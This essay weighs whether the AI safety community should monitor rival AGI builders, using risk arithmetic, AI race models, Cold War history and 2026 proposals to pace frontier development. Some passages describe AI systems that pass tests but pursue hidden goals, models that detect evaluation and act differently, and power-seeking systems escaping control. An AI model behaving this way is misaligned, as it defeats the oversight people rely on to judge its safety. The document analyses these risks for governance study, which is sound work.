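Even if a careful developer builds AGI first, monitoring the others still matters unless that developer can stop them or protect people from what they build. *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes a case in which a safe AGI arrives first but isn't good enough at defence to prevent harm from an unsafe one that follows soon afterwards. According to the essay, small teams have tended to be close behind large ones and to reproduce their results with far fewer resources, and large organisations probably couldn't keep their software secret from a determined and well-funded thief.

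Nick Bostrom compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In the AGI version of this argument, every builder draws a ball. If each of *n* builders independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, this is 5% for one builder, about 23% for five and about 40% for ten. The total rises even if nobody races or cuts corners and every new builder is as careful as the first.

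The assumption that risks are independent is as doubtful here as it was for self-modification. If all the builders use one training method that either gives systems safe goals or doesn't, the total risk stays at 5% however many builders there are. The true figure is probably between 5% and the total for independent risks. If about half of each builder's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest from its own mistakes, the total risk from ten builders is about 25%.

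Frontier companies probably pose many of the same risks, since they train similar networks in similar ways. Someone already monitoring nine of them would therefore learn little from following a tenth that does the same thing, and might learn more from studying their shared method. A team copying the learning methods of the brain would make different mistakes.

The formula also treats all builders as equally dangerous, but monitoring helps most when they aren't. If four builders each pose a 1% risk and a fifth poses a 20% risk, the total is again about 23%. Identifying the fifth builder and getting it to be as careful as the rest would reduce the total to about 5%. If all five had started at 5% instead, getting one of them down to 1% would have reduced the total only to about 19%.

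There are reasons to expect such differences. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people decide separately whether something is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody. If nine companies judge a design too dangerous to run and the tenth disagrees, the tenth runs it. The urn argument is slightly different, since it needs only repeated risks and would hold even if all the builders agreed, but the two can combine. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse. If several powers reasoned this way, the result would be "global Russian roulette". If three of them each ran an independent 10% risk, the combined risk would be 27%.

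The urn analogy leaves out how one builder can help the others. A responsible company might find a reliable way to align AI systems and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training makes systems seek power. Either could lower the risk of every later draw. But sharing an alignment method could mean handing valuable secrets to competitors, and proof of danger helps only if the other builders respond to it.

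Whether one good builder can make up for one bad one also depends on whether it's easier to protect people than to kill or coerce them. People are easy to kill and give in to threats against their families, which seems to favour the attacker. Good builders plausibly make more difference while systems are too weak to do great harm, and bad ones once a system could design a weapon that could kill most of humanity.

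#### One project or several

If every extra builder adds risk, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. A US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government create a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the West's projects into one would do more harm than good, but describes the answer as very unclear.

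A merger would remove most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. It adds that competition has some safety benefits, because companies have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals.

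Pooling computing power could ease or intensify the race with China. It might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China might also be difficult to stop when stopping was most necessary.

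Forethought worries mainly that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so its staff could more easily build secret loyalties into a system. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall behind. It would also work closely with a government headed by one president. Rules could limit all of this, but the people in charge could drop them once they were powerful enough. Competition is harder to remove, because a company can't get rid of its competitors by changing a policy.

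A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would be a much more valuable target. Suppose that thieves have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. If there are three projects, the thieves have to divide their efforts and have only a 33% chance against each, but their chance of breaking into at least one is still about 70% if the attempts are independent. Forethought responds that the government could provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them, which would lower all of these probabilities.

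Much of this depends on how likely misalignment is. Forethought puts the chance of doom from it below 10%, and says a higher figure could outweigh its concern about power. That seems right, because who owns a system matters less if nobody can control it. But if builders merge, more depends on how each remaining one turns out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project could monopolise the computing resources needed for frontier training, which would come close to banning it elsewhere. It warns that if the project was not cautious and secure enough, it might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

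Forethought concludes that whether there is one project or several matters much less than whether either arrangement is a good or bad version of its kind. Monitors therefore need to know who controls the best system as well as how many projects there are. Who has that control would matter even more after a merger, when no rival companies would be left to help monitors find out.

### Outsiders can tell which builders are dangerous in time

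The most serious doubt is whether even the builders can tell how their AI will behave. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he was more afraid of programmers misunderstanding their AI than of an AI misunderstanding the world. He imagined a system whose real goal is to produce smiles, which at first it can only do by making people happy. Its makers test it 10,000 times, and each time people end up happier. Once the system is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it does that instead, which the successful tests did not predict.

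Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, thought this AI sounded badly designed. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the system in his example copes well, since it achieves its goal before and after the change and surprises only its makers.

Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate, and that racing makes builders more secretive. An outsider therefore has less information than the builder, whose own information may be misleading.

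Monitors can compare builders without certifying any system as safe. Yudkowsky thought that a safe project would need far more concern about safety than he saw anywhere in the field, and from the very start. If he was right, a lack of concern should show in what a team publishes and whom it hires, years before there is a system to test. This makes careless builders easier to identify than safe ones, since a team that talks about safety may do little about it, but one that openly dismisses the subject probably means what it says.

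Even a fairly good watcher would raise many false alarms, because dangerous builders are presumably a minority. Suppose six of the 72 programmes in the 2020 survey had been dangerous. A watcher who spotted half of those six and wrongly suspected one in ten of the others would have suspected about ten programmes, only three of them dangerous. That might be good enough for deciding whom to study more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

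This argument depends heavily on the warning coming in time. Yudkowsky didn't expect a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, and said he would be much more optimistic if he did. The attack on Hugging Face looks rather like an early event in such a series, and it makes a timely warning more believable for companies that train similar agents. It offers much less reassurance about other kinds of builder. Rendall and colleagues, like Byrnes, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. How often outsiders have found hidden programmes in the past is better evidence than any general argument about whether a warning would come in time.

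### Someone can act on a warning

Someone who finds a dangerous project through monitoring can try to persuade its builders, offer them safety methods, alert officials or the public, or change the community's own plans.

Persuasion requires access to decision-makers and an argument that appeals to their interests. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. If this is right, a watcher can ask a builder to slow down without asking for a sacrifice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that cooperation and deterrence can influence whether an opponent races at all.

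A builder can answer that a long lead gives it time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely for this reason, then use part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the winner will care about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human goals. The Institute had its own doubts about persuasion in 2013. In one reply to Fox and Sotala, the writer suggested that outreach might be premature, because without clearer arguments and more progress on safety it would fail to persuade even a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers. The same writer quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

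Safety methods offered to another builder have to suit a system the builder has already designed. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing some results to a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world to make its AI safe. He thought a safety researcher might be able to reuse individual parts of such a system, but probably couldn't add safety to the whole. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, where the more technical work researchers have done on safety, the later a builder can add it. Methods that a builder has to adopt from the start take less technical work but far more outreach, because somebody has to convince the builder early.

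Steinhardt's version seems more useful for monitoring, since it implies that early detection and good safety research can partly substitute for each other. Both fail if the builder is indifferent to human survival, because, as one commenter on Fox and Sotala's essay noted, such a builder would never use the safety methods. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about governments. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other forms of cooperation failed, and that it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it.

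Alerting officials helps only if the evidence convinces them and they have the power to intervene. This is a particular problem when the builder is a government. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a forum post from December 2013, discussed how to slow down AGI projects run by the American defence and intelligence community. It considered that community a leading candidate to build AGI because it could provide massive funding and recruit top or near-top researchers in secret. A commenter objected that anyone powerful enough to create a secret project was unlikely to stop because of a leak, and that exposing one unsafe project might inspire others. Exposure could also lead a government to speed up its work and hide it better, so whether warnings do more good than harm depends partly on how rivals react to news of each other.

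The community can change its own plans without anyone else's agreement. If brain-like systems were pulling ahead, for example, safety researchers could start studying reward functions. Fox and Sotala reasoned this way when they looked at OpenCog and concluded that somebody should be working on safety for messy systems. But researchers must be able and willing to switch. MIRI already suspected in 2013 that the fastest route ran through machine learning, but concentrated on mathematical theory because it doubted that anyone could make the fast route safe. More information about other builders would probably not have changed its mind.

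The first three of these actions work best on a builder that is public and at least somewhat worried about safety, which is probably not the most dangerous kind. If a builder is hidden or indifferent to safety, the community might be able to change only its own plans, which makes detecting that builder less valuable.

### Monitoring does more good than safety research

Fox and Sotala themselves raised the best argument against this premise. Resources were limited, and the people building messy AGI systems might be better placed than the Institute to develop safety measures for those systems. The Institute was the only organisation really working on a formal theory of safe AI, so perhaps it should concentrate on that. They still wanted it to promote safety to other researchers, which takes less effort than tracking them.

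Muehlhauser gave several reasons for moving from strategy research to technical work at the start of 2013. He thought nobody else was going to make the technical progress. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems, not "from a philosopher's chair". Technical problems attracted stronger researchers and got more attention from universities. Other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had also taken over some of the strategic work.

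The first and last of these reasons depend on who else is doing the work, so they can change. Builders now have their own safety researchers, so an additional researcher adds less than in 2013, but so does an additional person monitoring the leading builders. Muehlhauser's point about insight is more durable. Someone who has tried to make a system safe is more likely to recognise a dangerous design, so a community that gave up research to focus on monitoring might gradually get worse at it.

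#### A rough estimate

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe from outside builders if the community doesn't watch them, *d* the chance that watching detects the dangerous one in time, and *a* the chance that the resulting warning averts the harm. Watching might also backfire, for instance by making rivals hurry. Let *h* be the chance of this and *x* the amount it would add to the risk. The net reduction in risk is

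*r* · *d* · *a* − *h* · *x*.

The values *r* = 0.10, *d* = 0.5, *a* = 0.05, *h* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.01 are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. With these values, the benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Monitoring therefore lowers the risk by 0.0005, which is 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. If that reduction were real, it would be a major achievement for a handful of people, because the risk is to the survival of everyone alive.

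The result is extremely fragile, though. If the other inputs stay the same, each of these changes is enough to turn the gain into a loss:

| Input | Starting value | Monitoring does net harm if the input |
|---|---|---|
| *r*, risk from outside builders | 10% | falls below 8% |
| *d*, chance of detection in time | 50% | falls below 40% |
| *a*, chance that a warning averts the harm | 5% | falls below 4% |
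| *h*, chance that watching backfires | 20% | rises above 25% |
| *x*, risk added if it does | 1 percentage point | rises above 1.25 percentage points |

None of these changes is large compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The chance that a warning averts the harm is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on who the builder is and who hears the warning. If that chance is 10%, monitoring lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but at 1% it raises the risk by 0.15 points.

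People also disagree widely about *r*. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Setting *r* at 50% gives a gain of slightly more than one percentage point. But someone who raises *r* because they think alignment is nearly impossible should also lower *a*, since they should doubt that a warning would help.

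Detection needs similar care, because the community can't count it as a benefit of its own work if journalists or officials would have caught the dangerous builder anyway. If they would catch it 40% of the time and the community would raise this to 50%, *d* is only 10%. With the other inputs unchanged, monitoring then raises the risk by 0.15 percentage points.

Even if monitoring reduces risk overall, it should take priority only if it does so more than other work the same people could do. Suppose their safety research would remove one hundredth of the 10% risk, or 0.1 percentage points. That is twice the reduction from monitoring under the starting values. Monitoring would match it if the chance that a warning averts the harm were 6% instead of 5%. Monitoring is therefore harmful if this chance is below 4%, useful but worse than safety research between 4% and 6%, and better than safety research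 above 6%. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell which range it falls in.

The formula is more useful for deciding how much to monitor. The first few people can quietly read the obvious sources and find the most visible problems. In a larger effort, each new discovery takes more work, and the builders are more likely to be alarmed. Suppose a small effort has a 30% chance of detecting the dangerous builder and a 5% chance of backfiring, compared with 50% and 20% for a larger one. The small effort would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, twice as much as the larger one, and leave most of the community free to do research.

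## Whether knowing about rivals slows a race or speeds it

In the rough estimate above, monitoring had a 20% chance of backfiring, for instance by making rivals hurry. The real chance depends on what builders do when they learn how far the others have got. A builder that learns it is well ahead may decide it has time to be careful, but one with a rival close behind may drop its precautions. Two mathematical models compare these reactions, and the later one gives a less alarming result than the earlier one.

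### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

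A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* sets how much teams differ in capability. If *μ* is small, they are all about equally capable, and skimping on safety is the main way to get ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They do this under three conditions:

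- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team.

Safety can't go above 1, so a team takes full precautions whenever its formula gives more than that.

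With two teams and public information, the leader's choice is easy to derive. Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which makes overtaking worth just under *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader can go no higher than that without losing the race. Its safety level is

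*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can take full precautions, because a rival would have to halve its safety to catch up and would gain nothing by it. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. Both teams can see that a disaster is 90% likely, and neither can do better by being more careful alone.

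The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability *μ* | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and their own, the greater the danger. The last row is an exception, which they acknowledge in the body of the paper. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everything is public, danger arises whenever the second team is close to the first. Close rivals are the bigger problem if capabilities vary widely. If they vary little and the teams don't hate each other, weak winners are the bigger problem, so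 openness is safer.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. With public information, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 45%. When capabilities are private and *μ* is large, extra teams can make the race safer, because they make it less likely that every team is weak. At a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

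Total ignorance is safest in this model, but nobody can choose it any more. Armstrong and colleagues thought it resembled AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. A frontier developer in 2026 knows how well its own models perform and can look up the scores of its rivals' public models, but not how good their unreleased ones are. Anyone who found this out and published it would move the race from private towards public information, which on these figures might make it safer or more dangerous.

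### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up, with two states as the competitors, but let the weaker one win sometimes. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

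1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better score always wins and the leader's safety again comes to the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, which confirms the earlier formula.

Whether openness helps depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest advantage decides the race, but much less reason if the outcome is mostly luck. The role of luck affects states' behaviour less when they can't see each other, because a state that suspects it is behind keeps taking risks. Public information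 can also show such a state that it is too far behind for the risks to be worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, similarly finds that a laggard that is not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness helps early on or in a new field, and is dangerous in the final stages or when the research is well established. AI has examples of both. The frontier companies train similar networks by similar methods, and more compute has fairly reliably brought better results, so a race among them may be quite decisive. Proof that two of them were equally advanced might be among the worst things a monitor could publish. Nobody knows how to build a brain-like learning system, so news of a rival's attempt would probably cause less of a scramble, at least until somebody was close to succeeding.

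Beliefs about decisiveness can do damage even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may lead states to take needless risks. Their example, the excitement about large language models, now looks like a poor one, but the warning applies to anyone who monitors builders for a living. They have reason to make a rival's progress sound impressive, since alarming reports get more attention and funding.

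The later model also addresses a gap in the earlier one, which assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. The urn argument counts the risk from every builder, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can do harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. When no state knows any capability, including its own, and enmity is at its maximum, states that would otherwise have accepted some risk choose half as much safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

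Among other simplifications, both models fix capability from the start, so nobody can use information about a rival to copy its methods, though real rivals do. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying on the American atomic bomb project sped up the Soviet one by a year or two. A report on how a builder achieved its results could also speed up its competitors, regardless of its effect on anyone's caution, whereas a report on how careless the builder is would give them little to copy.

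### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared what it could lead to. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme, because they believed Germany might build a bomb first. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

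Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, points out that there was hardly a race to build the atomic bomb. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full programme. Its scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the principal scientist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans had the same worry. Their calculations made it look very unlikely, but Edward Teller and some colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test.

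Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to show how a race becomes more decisive. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long they would need to build a bomb. They were spending heavily, had stopped publishing, and knew very little about their rival. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

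Better information in 1942 might therefore have prevented a good deal of haste, but good information did not stop the project in 1944. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat decided he no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos. He was the only scientist to resign over it, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why he was leaving. The rest kept working through Germany's surrender in May 1945 to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The war with Japan had given the project another use, and by then it had a large staff and years of work behind it.

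### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands during the 1960s. If that had been right, a surprise attack could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

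Daniel Ellsberg worked on this danger at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. According to Belfield, he and another young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles. The United States had about forty.

The bluff fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues quite well. Khrushchev seems to have hoped that the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up. But he provided no proof, so the Americans suspected they were losing, couldn't see how far ahead their rival was, and hurried. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviets had credibly revealed what they had.

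This is harder to reconcile with what the Americans did once they knew there was no missile gap. By 1965 they had more than a thousand missiles. Belfield concedes that they didn't slow down when the gap disappeared, and agrees with a commenter that stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it. The Army and Navy had doubted the Air Force's figures for years without much effect. Secrecy made stopping even harder, because the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret and few people learned that the reason for the build-up had gone.

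The way the Americans broke the news may have done harm too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, let the Soviets know in a speech that their bluff had failed. The speech came four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, and the Soviets took it as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield suggests that it contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. That link is speculative, but the speech did make relations with the Soviets worse, even though the information was correct and meant to reassure Americans.

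#### What two cases can't show

Belfield adds further mistakes of the same kind. Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence credited the Soviets with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had 30 of the main type, and design flaws kept those from reaching the American mainland. President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but in the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest such programme in history, partly because it assumed that the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. This suggests that a builder may not be able to calm its rivals simply by announcing that it has stopped.

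None of this shows that people usually exaggerate their rivals. The Americans expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets did it in four years. A commenter objected that Belfield had concentrated on cases that supported one conclusion. Belfield agreed that the cases establish no general pattern and said he meant them as a caution. He also thinks the scientists of 1939 were arguably right to act on what they knew. A German bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one could justify a large effort. His guess that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade depends on what the United States would otherwise have done, which nobody can check.

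Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate each combination in their model. Their example of a close race in the open is the Space Race, in which the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. Their example of a close race in secret is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. South Africa is an odd example of a close race, since six bombs left it far behind both superpowers.

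The German bomb and the missile gap show that intelligent, well-informed people can spend years racing a rival that isn't racing. OpenAI and Anthropic can't make that mistake about each other, since they plainly are competing, but governments can. Belfield's main fear is an American sprint to AGI prompted by a Chinese one that turns out not to exist. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the case for such a sprint rests partly on the assumption that some other country is already racing or is likely to. A watcher who could test that assumption early, before a government had hired thousands of people and built its data centres, would be more useful than one who measured the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence from 1944 and 1961 suggests that the same finding would be much less useful afterwards.

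### Slowing down together

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that understanding the danger would not be enough to make builders slow down. Investors normally wait when a mistake would be costly, but the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive, and in the paper's model the players race however large the catastrophe is. Because everyone shares the disaster, a builder that expects its rival to go ahead regardless can't escape it by holding back, and would give up its chance of winning. Making the disaster sound worse won't change that calculation, but credible news that the rival has stopped might.

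In both race models, information means knowing how capable a rival is. An agreement to slow down depends on knowing whether the rival is keeping its word. A small extension of the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows the difference. Two builders know they are equally capable, and their enmity is 0.5. Neither has a lead, so both drop their precautions entirely, which makes disaster certain and leaves each with a payoff of 0. If both promise full safety and keep the promise, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of 0.75. But a builder that secretly lowers its safety to 0.99 wins outright and raises its average payoff to 0.99, so the promise won't last without checks.

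Now suppose there is a chance *q* that the other builder finds out about the cheating in time and returns to racing. Cheating is then worth 0.99 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 0.75 from keeping the promise once *q* is above about 24%. If enmity is 1, keeping the promise is worth only 0.5, so *q* has to be above about 49%. Detection doesn't have to be certain, but it has to be about twice as likely between bitter enemies. But the profitable breach in this example is only a 1% cut in precautions, which an outsider reading job advertisements and electricity contracts would not notice.

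#### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the use of AI systems to do AI research. According to IFP, an American think tank, they wanted the American government to build the capacity to pace such research through international coordination. In September Amodei (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the signatories' employers, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

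In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access of the kind its employees have. The evaluators would confirm that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished product. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei expects this step to go better if evaluators are already in place to verify compliance, and says that some of it would need government support because of legal obstacles. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, which he admits would be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

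Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit them too. The evaluators could notice small breaches that outsiders can't, so outsiders would have little need to monitor whether these two companies keep their promises. Outsiders could still check that the evaluators exist, that they can publish what they find, and that other companies have admitted them.

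Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a poor substitute for slowing down, because companies would keep improving their models while their rivals and the public knew less about their progress.

Commercial pressure obviously threatens any voluntary agreement. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, which helped keep DNA research from getting ahead of its safety rules, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The article suggests that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for restraint.

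#### The United States and China

Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't let China overtake and supports limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

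The race formula shows why this combination is awkward. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, so restricting a rival's chips should help. But if the restrictions increase enmity by the same proportion as the lead, the leader is no safer. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the lead rises to 0.3 and the enmity to 0.75, it is still 0.4. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead to buy time and bargaining power, while keeping the option of cooperation open. Both aims are reasonable, but the first could undermine the second.

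Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the American side also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. IFP wants the United States to use the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose a much stricter deal in which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central because the parties don't trust each other. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can work depends on the size of the gap between the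 two countries, so both would need to know fairly accurately how large it is.

There is a serious argument that restraint doesn't require monitoring. *The Hopium Wars* calls the contest a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes, because nobody knows how to control AGI. Countries adopted safety standards for medicines and aircraft to protect themselves, without waiting for their rivals. On this view, the United States and China would each stop their own companies from building AGI as soon as they understood the danger, and would coordinate afterwards.

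A country can protect its people from an unsafe medicine by banning it, even if other countries don't, but a country that bans AGI is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere. A government that was certain AGI would destroy it should still stop, since finishing first would only bring the disaster sooner. A government that thought the risk was 20% might well prefer to take that risk itself rather than let a rival take it and win. Most governments are likely to be uncertain, so information about what a rival is doing could matter a great deal to them.

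The time for gathering that information may be short. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites nuclear verification as a model, which took long work by scientists, engineers and diplomats. But *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a deal with China would come out of a presidential emergency meeting, with officials using whatever was available. If so, a reliable record of who is building what would be most useful if it existed beforehand.

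### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree to slow down might still force each other to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI system that could dominate it, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Since every power could expect this, none would gain by racing to build superintelligence. The three call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it could be more stable if states agreed in advance on what would provoke an attack.

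Nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A preventive attack on an AI project is supposed to come before the dangerous system exists, so each state has to judge how close its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets unreliable signals about another's weapons programme. In that model, the best predictor of preventive war is how soon the strong state thinks the other will finish, rather than whether the programme exists. How soon a rival will finish is about the hardest thing to find out about an AI project, because other states can see its data centres but not an algorithmic advance that halves the computing it needs.

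Errors in both directions are dangerous. The threat of sabotage won't deter a state that thinks it can hide its progress, and a state that overestimates its rival may attack a project that poses no immediate threat. The missile gap shows how large such errors can be. If the United States had decided in 1958 to strike once the Soviets had a hundred missiles, its intelligence estimates could have led it to attack in 1960, when they had about four.

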